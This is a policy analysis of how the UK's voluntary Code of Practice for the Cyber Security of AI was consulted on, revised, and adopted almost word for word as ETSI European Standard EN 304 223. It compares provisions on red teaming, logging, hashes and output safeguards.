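# What happens to national AI security and safety codes when they become formal standards

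## How a government code becomes a formal standard

A voluntary code is a government document that recommends practices but creates no legal duties. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has approved by consensus, for common and repeated use. Some governments submit their AI security or safety codes to such a body. A committee redrafts the text, the body's members vote on it, and the body publishes it under its own number. During this process, each provision (one numbered statement of what someone is to do) can stay the same, become weaker or stronger, or be removed. The UK did this with its code on the cyber security of AI, which became the European Standard EN 304 223.

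### Why a government hands over its own text

The UK set out its reasons for turning its code into a formal standard in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a 2024 consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT mainly wanted many countries to agree on the same minimum requirements, because cyber risks to AI cross borders, and a UK document could not bring about that agreement alone. International standards also have a trade advantage, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives them a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in the rules for their technical work. A country that bases a product rule on an international standard is therefore less exposed to trade complaints.

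Buyers were another concern, because DSIT found that many organisations adopting AI had no clear idea what security to expect from developers. A standard gives certification firms something to test against and developers a way to stand out from competitors. It also gives purchasers ready-made terms. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, written for DSIT, lists supplier requirements, procurement and audits among the uses of the new European Standard.

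A code can also be a basis for legislation. The UK published a code for internet-connected consumer products in 2018 and later built on it with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which made security requirements for these products mandatory.

Once a text is in committee, the government that wrote it is one of many participants and no longer controls it. DSIT expected its code only to "help inform" the eventual standard. However, DSIT did make the text easy to adopt, because the draft code already used "shall" and "should" the way standards bodies do.

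### The three routes

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a non-profit association whose members are organisations, not countries. Its statutes list government administrations, manufacturers, network operators, universities, research bodies and consultancies among the membership categories (ETSI, 2026). Full members must have their seat in Europe, including countries outside the EU, and others can join as associates. Four members can propose a piece of work, which a technical committee then drafts.

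A Technical Specification is the quick option. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, the committee that writes it also approves it. A European Standard (EN) takes longer because the draft goes out to national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. They consult at home and cast votes weighted by country. Approval requires 71% of the weighted votes. Technical comments go back to the committee, so the wording can still change. After publication, the national organisations must adopt the EN as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

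**ISO/IEC.** The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 handles AI, and SC 27 handles information security. The members are national bodies, one per country. Each chooses whether to join a committee as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer. Experts write the drafts in working groups, acting in a personal capacity.

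A draft becomes an International Standard if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes from national bodies are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do objections without technical reasons. ISO/IEC allow no technical changes during the final vote, so members negotiate the wording earlier, while the committee is seeking consensus. The chair has to judge whether an important interest maintains "sustained opposition", but even then the opponents have no veto.

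ISO/IEC also have a shortcut: a committee can vote by simple majority to adopt an outside organisation's published document as a Publicly Available Specification, which lasts at most six years. In principle, a committee could adopt a government code almost whole this way.

**CEN and CENELEC** are the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, respectively. Their members are national standards bodies and national electrotechnical committees (ANSI, *About the European Standards Organizations*, 2013). Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the three European standards organisations.

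The European Commission can issue a standardisation request, a formal order that sets out what standards must cover. Requested standards follow different voting rules. CEN's *Voting policy* provides for two counts, one of all members and one of a subset that CEN calls "Blue-type" members. If the two disagree, the subset's vote decides after discussion. At ETSI, only national bodies from EU member states give final approval to a requested standard. The UK can therefore vote on an ordinary ETSI European Standard, but not on the final approval of a requested one.

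| Document | Who approves it | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI Technical Specification (TS) | The technical committee that drafted it | Yes |
| ETSI Technical Report (TR) | The technical committee that drafted it | No |
| ETSI Standard (ES) | All full and associate members, 71% of weighted votes | Yes |
| ETSI European Standard (EN) | National organisations, 71% of weighted votes | Yes |
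| ISO/IEC International Standard | National bodies: two-thirds of participating members for, at most a quarter of all votes against | Yes |
| ISO/IEC Technical Specification | Two-thirds of participating members | Yes |
| ISO/IEC Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of participating members | Yes |
| ISO/IEC Technical Report | Simple majority of participating members | No |
| CEN-CENELEC EN or TS | National members; the "Blue-type" count prevails for requested work | Yes |

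The same label can mean different things at different standards organizations. National bodies have voted on a Technical Specification from ISO/IEC, but not on one from ETSI.

### What one verb does

Standards writers use a small, fixed set of verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. ETSI bars "must" except in direct quotation, while the ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) allow it only for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute.

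For example, a provision might read, "Developers shall test each model for poisoned training data before release." (Poisoned data is data that an attacker has tampered with to change how a model behaves.) An auditor checking a claim of conformity can ask for the test record of every released model. If one is missing, the claim fails, because a requirement permits no deviation.

If the clause says "should" instead of "shall", the developer can reply that it considered the test and preferred another method, or none. The auditor can record that reply but cannot refuse a finding of conformity because of it. If the clause says "may", the auditor has nothing to ask for.

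A requirement worded with "shall" can still demand little or be hard to verify. A developer could satisfy "Developers shall consider testing each model" with the minutes of a meeting. "Developers shall carry out appropriate tests" leaves the developer and the auditor to argue about which tests are appropriate. Under ISO/IEC drafting rules, requirements must be objectively verifiable and may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong". This is hard to achieve for AI security, because many of the properties people care about have no agreed test.

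Under another ISO/IEC rule, writers are to specify performance rather than design wherever possible. In the drafting rules' example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement, and the better version sets stability and strength criteria that a table of any design could meet. A code that names a particular safeguard may therefore leave committee with a broader duty in its place, even if no member wanted a weaker text. This approach works well for tables because a laboratory can test their stability and strength. Without a comparable test, removing the named safeguard leaves an auditor with much less to check.

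A provision's force also depends on where it appears. Normative text contains the provisions that count towards a claim of conformity. Informative text helps the reader, and under ETSI's definition an editor could remove it without changing the technical substance. Some annexes are informative, and so are some whole documents. ETSI's Technical Reports and Guides are entirely informative, and an ISO/IEC Technical Report may not contain even recommendations. A safeguard that moves from a standard into a companion report is still published, often in more detail, but an auditor can no longer require it.

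Ignoring informative text can be risky, even though it is non-binding. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, warn that judges and business partners may conclude that a company knew the content and should have followed it. They advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out.

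### The legal ladder

A voluntary code is the least binding form. Even where it uses the word "shall", its requirements apply only to those who choose to follow it. DSIT's draft defined "shall" as "a requirement for the voluntary Code".

A published standard has more standing than the government code it came from, but no more legal force of its own. ISO and IEC state that a document does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, though legislation or a contract can. The same is true of European Standards (ENs). National standards bodies must adopt an EN and withdraw conflicting national standards, but companies remain free to ignore it. In practice, a large customer can leave its suppliers little choice by writing the standard into its contracts.

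The next stage is the harmonised standard. An EU product law typically sets out broad "essential requirements", which BSI's *Glossary of standardization terms* describes as the core of the law on matters such as safety and health. The Commission then requests standards that supply the technical detail, and when it cites one of them in the EU's Official Journal, the text becomes a harmonised standard. A maker that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, the product can then go on the market "without further administrative procedures". Using the standard remains optional, but few makers will want to do without it, because they would have to prove compliance from scratch.

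The presumption of conformity begins only when a standard is cited, which is a separate step from publication. The first European standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The EU's AI Act also relies on citation to create the presumption.

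At the most binding level, a legislature writes the provision into law, as the UK did when it drew on its 2018 code for connected products. Compliance is then mandatory, and the duty doesn't depend on the standards body or the market. A law can also cite a standard by number. ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023) gives the example of an EU directive on the accessibility of public-sector websites, which refers to EN 301 549.

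Some of the rules for making standards may soon change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation that would repeal the present one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission wants to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It also wants wider use of technical specifications from outside the three recognised bodies, and clearer rules for "common specifications", a back-up for cases where no standard is ready. Trade associations were still arguing over the details in December (Small Business Standards, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026), and the existing rules remain in force.

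### Six outcomes, and two things to track

Six words describe what can happen to a provision between one document and the next. The examples below all start from the invented sentence about poisoned data.

| Outcome | Meaning | What becomes of the invented provision |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The duty and the verb stay the same; any edits are cosmetic | "Developers shall test every model for poisoned training data before it is released." |
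| Diluted | The provision becomes weaker, through its verb or through the loss of a stated measure's substance | "Developers should test each model for poisoned training data before release." |
| Generalised | A broader duty replaces the specific measure, with more ways to satisfy it | "Developers shall manage risks to the integrity of training data." |
| Hardened | The provision becomes stronger, through its verb, an attached test or the force of law | "Developers shall test each model for poisoned training data before release, using the method in Annex A." |
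| Moved | The provision leaves the requirements for a companion guide that binds no one | The test appears as an example in a Technical Report |
| Dropped | The provision has no counterpart in the standard or its guide | Nothing remains |

Telling a "generalised" duty from a "diluted" one takes some judgement. A broader duty that still gives an auditor something definite to check has only been generalised. Whatever verb it uses, the duty has also been diluted if the developer could meet it without changing its practices.

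"Hardened" can refer to a change in a code's wording or a change in its legal effect, and one is often a poor guide to the other. EN 304 223 kept the UK code's text almost word for word and rose in status from a national code to a European Standard, yet no company has a legal duty to follow it. Conversely, a committee might weaken a provision heavily and the Commission might then cite the standard in the Official Journal, so that the weakened version affects which products reach the EU market. Comparing only the wording would make the UK text look like a success and the weakened provision a failure, while comparing only legal status would give the opposite result. Each provision therefore needs two entries, one for how its wording changed and one for who, if anyone, has to follow it.

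## What the UK consultation cut, kept and strengthened

The wording of the UK code changed most before it reached a standards body. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, published guidelines in November 2023. DSIT turned these into a draft code in May 2024 and published the final code on 31 January 2025. DSIT consulted the public on the draft and later published its reasons for most of the edits.

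### From advice to numbered provisions

The NCSC wrote the guidelines with its US counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), one of the co-publishers, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. The NCSC presented the contents as "suggested behaviours", and most of the text describes a careful provider in the present tense ("You know where your assets reside"). Readers cannot tell from this wording which practices are essential.

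To write a code, DSIT had to decide. Its draft sorted the advice into 12 principles and 73 provisions, each with a verb and a responsible party. "Developers" create AI models or systems, "System Operators" deploy them and "Data Controllers" manage the data. (The final code calls the last group "Data Custodians", because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law.)

DSIT also drew on research it had commissioned. One review found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 publications. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, though the sample was not representative of all businesses. A risk assessment collected 22 examples of attacks on AI. Only a few were real incidents, and the rest were demonstrations.

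Red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, was already optional in DSIT's draft before the consultation opened. The guidelines advise providers to release a model only after a security evaluation "such as benchmarking and red teaming". DSIT split this advice into two parts with different weight: developers "shall" test before release, but evaluations "should" involve red teaming or other adversarial testing.

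The advice on cryptographic hashes also became weaker. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Under the guidelines, providers share hashes of models and datasets as soon as training ends, so that recipients can check what they receive. In the draft, developers "should" merely record hashes in their documentation. The advice on providing guardrails for a model's outputs became stronger, changing from "if necessary" in the guidelines to "shall" in the draft.

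The guidelines advise providers to apply controls against malicious use of their systems and to make the most secure settings the default. The draft has no provision for either, although it says developers and operators "should" tell users which uses they prohibit.

Advice on risky capabilities became weaker at each stage. In the guidelines, providers explain these capabilities and users must opt in to them. In the draft, developers "shall" tell users about additional functionality and let them opt out. In the final code, operators "shall" tell users about security-relevant updates, but the code no longer gives users a choice. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that the draft provision would have been difficult to implement for open-source models.

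### Who answered, and what their answers can show

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 72 organisations that gave a headquarters location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% in the rest of Europe.

Respondents appeared to endorse the draft strongly. Of the 116 who answered the question, 80% agreed with publishing a voluntary code and basing a global standard on it, and 11% disagreed. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately. Support for including each principle ranged from 83% for supply-chain security to 90% for staff awareness.

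However, respondents voted on whole principles, so the percentages do not show how much support any one provision had. A respondent who wanted red teaming deleted and one who wanted it made compulsory could both vote to include the testing principle.

The edits came from written comments, which far fewer people supplied. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question mentioned it. Each open question drew between 27 and 65 answers, so five to ten mentions could be enough. DSIT acknowledged that many themes rested on similar feedback from a relatively small number of respondents, and it did not say who had asked for which change. Many responses came from trade associations, so one comment might represent a single person or much of an industry.

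The consultation produced little evidence on cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question on financial and other impacts, 62% expected some, but very few respondents supplied the data DSIT had asked for. Some respondents said particular principles were too burdensome, including those on supply chains, documentation and monitoring, but DSIT had almost no figures to check these claims against.

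After revising the code, DSIT tested it with "close stakeholders" in industry and government, whom it did not identify.

### Security for AI, but not safety from it

The draft applied to all AI technologies, which DSIT said included frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. But DSIT limited it to cyber security risks *to* AI, excluding wider safety issues and cyber security risks *from* AI.

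The code covers protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, but not testing whether the model would help a user attack a hospital's network. It also covers an attacker corrupting a recruitment model's training data, but not bias caused by the developer's careless training.

Half of the 100 respondents who answered a question about gaps in the draft thought something was missing, and much of what they proposed concerned ethics, bias or safety. DSIT rejected these proposals because other parts of the department dealt with those subjects. It cited the AI Safety Institute, a government body that was testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and the binding requirements that the government was then planning for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

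DSIT excluded safety provisions for an administrative reason, and did not argue that they would be impossible to write or test. Even before the consultation, the 2023 guidelines had left out tests for safety and fairness. DSIT applied the same boundary to individual words. One draft provision mentioned controls to ensure the "safety" of data, which DSIT changed to "security" in the final version.

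In practice, security and safety overlap. For example, limiting how fast users can query a model makes the model harder to copy and to misuse on a large scale. A company that follows the code may therefore reduce some safety risks, but only as a by-product.

The main text of the final code, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), does not mention frontier AI. It applies to "AI systems", including generative AI, and is not meant for academics whose systems will be used only for research. A footnote in the consultation response confirms that frontier models are still covered, but no provision is specific to them, so a frontier developer gets the same provisions as a small firm that trains a fraud detector.

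The final code dropped even the draft's one reference to dangerous capabilities, which listed "information about potentially unsafe capabilities" among the assets that a company might need to track and protect. The draft mentioned evaluations of what a model could do only as documents to keep safe, and the final code does not mention them.

### The draft and the final code compared

The code became stricter, judging only by the leading verb of each provision. "Shall" provisions rose from 43 of 73 in the draft to 49 of 72 in the final code, while "should" provisions fell from 29 to 23.

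However, the code became firmer mainly about what companies write down and pass on, and it became softer about how they check and restrain the system. All six supply-chain provisions now use "shall", up from three of six in the draft, as do four of the five provisions on communication with users, up from two of five. The number using "shall" fell from three of six to one of five for human responsibility, and from three of seven to two of six for testing.

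The table shows the main changes, using the numbers in the two codes. The consultation response sometimes uses different numbers, probably because DSIT renumbered the code after drafting the response. For example, according to DSIT, the provision on risk controls became 3.4 and changed from "should" to "shall". In the published code, that provision is 3.1.3, while 3.4 is a "should" provision about monitoring. Similarly, the response's 7.3 is 8.2 in the code, its 7.4 is 7.3, its 7.5 is 7.4, and its 8.2 is 8.3.

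| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 | Outcome | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | 1.1.1: shall review content at least every six months | 1.1: shall review content "regularly" | Diluted | Fixed periods are overly prescriptive |
| Resistance to attack | None | 2.2: shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Added | A few respondents suggested it |
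| External services | 2.3: shall control the data sent to outside services | 2.4: shall assess the AI security risks of any external component | Generalised | Broader wording would be clearer |
| Attackers | 3.1.2: shall list attackers' motives and possible routes | No list; 3.1 has a general duty to analyse threats | Moved | Too prescriptive for the code |
| Risk controls | 3.5: should seek to apply controls | 3.1.3: shall apply controls | Hardened | Feedback |
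| Safeguards on outputs | 4.1: shall provide effective safeguards through non-AI components and processes | 4.1: should enable human oversight | Diluted | Some respondents misread the principle and others found it burdensome |
| Data controllers' security controls | 4.2: shall validate that developers have built them in | 4.4: should verify this | Diluted | None for the change of verb |
| Assets | 5.1: shall know where assets are and have accepted the risks | 5.1: shall maintain a comprehensive inventory | Hardened | Clarity about what the duty involves |
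| Recovery | 5.3: shall be able to restore a known good state | 5.3: shall have disaster recovery plans for attacks on AI; 5.3.1: should be able to restore a known good state | Diluted | Feedback |
| Incidents | 6.4: shall create an incident management plan | 6.5: shall create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Hardened | Feedback |
| Failover | 7.3: should be ready to switch mission-critical systems to alternatives | None | Dropped | None |
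| Public training data | 7.3.1: shall validate that the data will not compromise security | 8.2: shall document where the data came from and how the model uses it | Diluted | A new focus on documentation |
| Hashes | 8.1.1: should record hashes or signatures | 8.1.2: shall release hashes for model components that others receive | Hardened | Recipients need them to verify components |
| Red teaming | 9.2.2: should involve red teaming or other adversarial testing | 9.2.1: should use independent security testers | Diluted | Too prescriptive, and no agreed international framework |
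| Benchmarking | 9.3: should benchmark throughout development | None | Dropped | Too high-level |
| User guidance | 10.3: developers should provide it | 10.2: operators shall provide it | Hardened | Feedback |
| Logging | 12.1: should log all inputs and outputs | 12.1: shall log system and user actions | Mixed | Confusion over "inputs and outputs" |
| End of life | None | 13.1 and 13.2: shall securely dispose of data and models | Added | Feedback and alignment with international work |

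Other provisions changed little or not at all. Developers "shall" still check and clean training data, and "should" still share their test findings with operators and treat a major update as a new version.

### Weaker checks and safeguards

DSIT removed red teaming from the code because some respondents found the testing provisions too detailed and no international framework for it existed. Red teaming matters most for large general-purpose models, because no checklist can fully cover their weaknesses.

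The second reason is partly persuasive. If one company's red teaming lasts a month and another's lasts an afternoon, an auditor has no agreed way to compare them. But the draft provision was only a recommendation, and it accepted "other adversarial testing" as an alternative, so no company could have failed an audit over it. DSIT also kept a recommendation to use independent testers with relevant skills, although it cited no agreed framework for judging those skills.

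Two testing requirements remain. Developers "shall" ensure that everything they release has been tested as part of a security assessment, and operators "shall" test before deployment. Neither specifies the kind of test, so a developer could argue that a scan for known software flaws is enough. The final code does add two recommendations, to check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model or its training data and whether they give users unintended influence over the system.

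The consultation cut more from the safeguards on outputs. The draft required developers and operators to put a non-AI check between a model's output and its effects, such as human oversight or an ordinary program with fixed rules that blocks certain commands. The provision in the final code covers only human oversight, which it recommends ("should"). Oversight becomes a requirement ("shall") only where a company has already chosen to rely on it to control a risk.

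A company can therefore use a second AI model to screen the first without breaching any provision. This is weaker if the same malicious input works on both models. DSIT kept a related requirement to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. That requirement limits the damage a bad output can do, but doesn't make companies check the output first.

Operators no longer have to be able to restore a known good state, meaning a version of the system they trust. This change is smaller than it sounds, because developers and operators must now test a recovery plan, and a serious test would show whether restoration works. An auditor can ask for the test results, but it is less clear that the auditor could refuse a finding of conformity because the results were bad.

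The draft duty may have been impossible to meet for public training data. A developer who trains on billions of web pages cannot show that none of them contains poisoned text. DSIT accepts this in the final code, noting that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Developers must instead document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they use it. They "should" also record the web address and the date and time of collection.

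These records help developers after data has been poisoned. If researchers report that someone tampered with a website in March, a developer can check whether it copied the site before or after that. But the duty has changed from preventing poisoning to tracing it. DSIT also dropped a recommendation to keep monitoring public data sources for changes, which would have been a practical way to prevent poisoning.

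Two of the changes that weakened the code have no published explanation. The provision on being ready to fail over to another system, which came from the 2023 guidelines, no longer appears. The response mentions the new number and wording of the check on data controllers' security controls, but not the change from "shall" to "should".

### Firmer duties, often for someone else

The provision on hashes is the clearest gain. It is easy to check whether the hashes have been released, and recipients can use them straight away. The provision also restores part of what the draft had lost from the 2023 guidelines, but the code mentions only model components, while the guidelines also cover datasets.

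Operators must give users accessible guidance that includes the system's limitations and the ways it might fail. This requirement is also concrete, because an auditor can read the guidance. The draft only recommended that developers provide it.

Other duties also shifted from developers to operators. In the draft, developers had to justify using poorly documented components and test that their models performed as intended. In the final code, operators justify the components and do the testing before deployment, with developers' support. Developers must still give operators the information they need for user guidance.

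A company that builds and deploys its own model has both roles, so the shift makes little difference to it. The shift matters more when a small business builds a product on another company's model. The 2023 guidelines warned that such users often lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks, and concluded that providers of AI components should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain.

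The stronger verb in the provision on risk controls achieves little. Operators now "shall" apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may weigh the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". An operator with a high tolerance can therefore accept most of its risks and still conform.

Logging became compulsory but less specific. An operator could meet the new wording by recording who logged in, when, and what the system did. That may not be enough to investigate a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, because the record need not include that text. Logging everything creates a privacy risk, since prompts often contain personal data, so the draft provision had been subject to privacy and data protection requirements. DSIT's only explanation for the new wording was that respondents had found "inputs and outputs" confusing.

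Provision 2.2, the most ambitious addition, requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Standards bodies prefer performance requirements of this kind, but this one has no threshold. Nobody can build a model that withstands every attack, and the code does not specify how many or which attacks a system must survive. DSIT also removed the code's recommendation to carry out adversarial testing, which is the obvious way to find out which attacks a system can withstand.

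The new principle on end of life fills a gap, because the 2023 guidelines mentioned decommissioning only in passing. It requires anyone who retires a model to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. DSIT based the principle partly on an OECD definition of the AI system lifecycle, which can include decommissioning.

Some of the smaller additions require developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, and require developers to give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection.

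### Dilution, or detail in its proper place?

DSIT did not want the code to be prescriptive. It held that a code should set out duties and a guide should explain how to fulfil them, and it commissioned an implementation guide from the IT company Kainos, with small and medium-sized businesses particularly in mind. Another reading of the record is that respondents talked DSIT out of its more demanding provisions.

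DSIT described demand for a guide as an "overarching theme" of the consultation responses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reporting on a workshop about the code, found that many organisations lack the awareness or technical capacity to deal with AI security risks. A short code with worked examples is more useful to them than a long list of requirements.

DSIT's claim that respondents were content with the existing level of detail is weaker. DSIT wrote that "a majority" had found the detail sufficient, and cited this as a reason not to add sub-provisions. But only 45% of the 107 respondents said it was sufficient, while 32% said it was not and 23% were unsure. Even among those who said it was sufficient and commented, the most common request was for more detail, including sub-provisions as well as guidance.

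Some provisions cut from the code were changed or left out when they moved to the guide. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* recommends red teaming, but suggests that large organisations review training material at least annually, half as often as in the draft. Its section on threats doesn't list attackers' motives, although DSIT said it had incorporated the draft provision that covered them into the guide.

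DSIT's answer is most convincing for provisions that prescribed a method or a timetable. Six months was an arbitrary interval, and a company can analyse threats well without a separate document on motives. Moving such details out of the code gives companies flexibility without weakening security much, provided the remaining duty is firm.

Moving provisions into a guide does not work when they require a result, such as being able to restore a system after an attack, switch to an alternative or keep a non-AI safeguard on outputs. A guide can explain how to achieve these results, but companies would no longer have a duty to do so.

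Red teaming is a method, so a guide is a reasonable place for the details of how to do it. But DSIT could have kept adversarial testing as a recommendation in the code with one sentence and left the choice of technique to the guide.

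## How the UK code passed through ETSI almost word for word

DSIT published its code on 31 January 2025. On 8 December it became a European Standard, ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Of the 72 provisions, 67 changed only in spelling and numbering. ETSI reworded the other five without making any of them stronger or weaker. Most of its changes were to definitions, references and explanatory text, though a few of these affect what the standard requires and from whom.

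### Why the UK went to ETSI

The government had chosen ETSI before it published the final code. In its press notice, the UK government (2025) said that ETSI's Securing AI committee would use the code to develop a global standard. The code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (UK government, 2025), lists the two documents the committee was to produce, TS 104 223 for the code and TR 104 128 for the implementation guide.

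ETSI suited the UK's aims partly because companies can join it directly, which they cannot do at ISO or IEC. The firms that would apply the standard could therefore argue over its wording themselves. ETSI's standards are also free. Estonia's national standards body, for example, sends readers to a free download instead of selling the ETSI standard. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards, which can put off the small businesses that DSIT hoped to reach.

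ETSI can also move quickly by publishing a text as a Technical Specification first and proposing it as a European Standard later. The UK already knew the process from taking its 2018 code for connected products through ETSI.

The choice had a drawback for a government that wanted worldwide agreement, because a European Standard creates obligations only for national standards bodies in Europe. Elsewhere, ETSI can only encourage people to use it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), an article promoting the standard, invites adoption worldwide. To make that easier, ETSI has mapped the requirements to AI security documents from Singapore and the US standards agency, NIST.

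### Two approvals in ten months

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the final code and its implementation guide |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI's committee completes TS 104 223, based on the code |
| May 2025 | ETSI publishes TR 104 128, based on the guide |
| 8 September 2025 | National consultation and voting open on the draft European Standard |
| 8 December 2025 | Voting closes and ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
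| 31 March 2026 | Last date for national bodies to announce the standard |
| 30 September 2026 | Last date for them to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards |

The committee finished the Technical Specification 74 days after DSIT published the code. According to the catalogue record for the ETSI specification, this was 18 days ahead of schedule. ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April, calling the 72 provisions "trackable principles".

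ETSI turned the specification into a European Standard through its EN Approval Procedure, which combines national consultation and voting in a single period. This period lasted three months and involved the national bodies of more than 30 countries. Slovenia, for example, closed its public enquiry on the draft on 30 November, eight days before the voting deadline. ETSI dates the standard's adoption to the day voting closed, so the committee had no time to renegotiate provisions in response to comments.

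The process took just over ten months, compared with a six-year average that the European Commission wants to reduce. Much of the usual work had taken place in London before ETSI began.

National bodies adopted the standard well before the deadline of 30 September 2026. Estonia's edition took effect on 31 December 2025 and Slovenia's appeared on 6 January 2026. The deadline obliged the British Standards Institution to withdraw any conflicting British Standard, but it did not affect the UK code, which belonged to DSIT, a government department, and was never a national standard. DSIT could therefore keep, change or withdraw the code.

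### The provisions compared

The code, the Technical Specification and the European Standard all have 13 principles and 72 provisions. In each document, 49 provisions contain a "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations. No numbered provision changed from "shall" to "should" or the reverse.

| Principle | Provisions | With "shall" | With "should" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff awareness | 5 | 4 | 1 |
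| 2. Secure design | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Security updates | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
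| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Most provisions in the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring are only recommendations. ETSI's members could have tried to strengthen these principles, but they approved the same balance of requirements and recommendations as in DSIT's code.

Four of the 49 "shall" provisions also contain a "should", which can limit what they require. For example, a company that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard, so the company can conform even if none of its providers do.

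ETSI's five edits to the provisions were small:

- In the provision on external providers, "this Code of Practice" became "the present document".
- Developers "can", no longer "may", share their log of changes to system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). DSIT had defined "may" as meaning that something was possible, for which ETSI uses "can".
- In the provision on transferring a model or its training data, ETSI supplied a missing word and again replaced "may" with "can".
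- The provision on protecting sensitive data gained a cross-reference to clause 5.2.3, "for details on securing data".
- The provision on cleaning data gained a cross-reference to clause 5.2.2, for provisions on open source.

Both cross-references seem wrong. Clause 5.2.3 is about the supply chain, and clause 5.2.2 is about infrastructure and does not mention open source. ETSI may have swapped the two references, since the infrastructure clause covers access to data and the supply-chain clause covers models from other sources.

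All five edits were already in the Technical Specification that ETSI (2025) published in April, so the committee made them during its 74 days. The provisions did not change between that version and the standard ETSI adopted after the national vote, though the vote gave them a stronger status. ETSI (2026) announced the new standard in January and described it as "reinforcing the principles" of the specification.

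### What changed around the provisions

One unnumbered recommendation did lose its force. DSIT had introduced principle 10 by saying that organisations "should also consider pre-deployment testing". ETSI turned this sentence into a note, which is only informative. The change makes little difference because principle 9 already requires operators to test a system before they deploy it.

ETSI removed most of the text that tied the code to the UK. DSIT's version referred readers to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, for guidance on personal data, and to a government code on cyber governance. ETSI deleted both references and changed "UK consumers" to "consumers". It still lists publications by the ICO and the NCSC as background reading.

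The loss of another UK reference, to DSIT's Software Code of Practice, may matter more. That code covers the security of ordinary software, and DSIT had told readers to treat the AI code as an addendum to it. Under EN 304 223, developers and operators "shall follow secure software supply chain processes", but there is no companion code to specify those processes. A company with poor general software security would get less direction from the European Standard than from the two UK codes.

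**Scope examples.** ETSI dropped a DSIT table that showed which codes were likely to apply to each of seven kinds of organisation. The table listed companies that only resell models as probably out of scope. Readers now have to work this out from the definitions, under which a reseller neither creates nor deploys a system. The table also contradicted DSIT's definitions. It classed an organisation that builds AI for its own use as a developer, but under the definitions an organisation that also deploys its own system is both a developer and an operator.

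ETSI added terms from the EU's AI Act to its definitions of developers and operators. Developers "can be" what the Act calls providers, while operators "can be" deployers, or providers if they change the system. This helps companies compare their duties under EN 304 223 and the Act, but conforming to the standard does not give them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

ETSI also widened the definition of a system operator, which affects more companies than any of its edits to the numbered provisions. DSIT defined operators as organisations responsible for deploying a model or system, and ETSI added those responsible for "its ongoing maintenance". A contractor that maintains a hospital's chatbot but did not install it now seems to count as an operator. To claim conformity, the contractor has to meet the requirements for operators on matters such as logging, recovery plans and telling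 users about security updates. ETSI kept the same verbs in those provisions.

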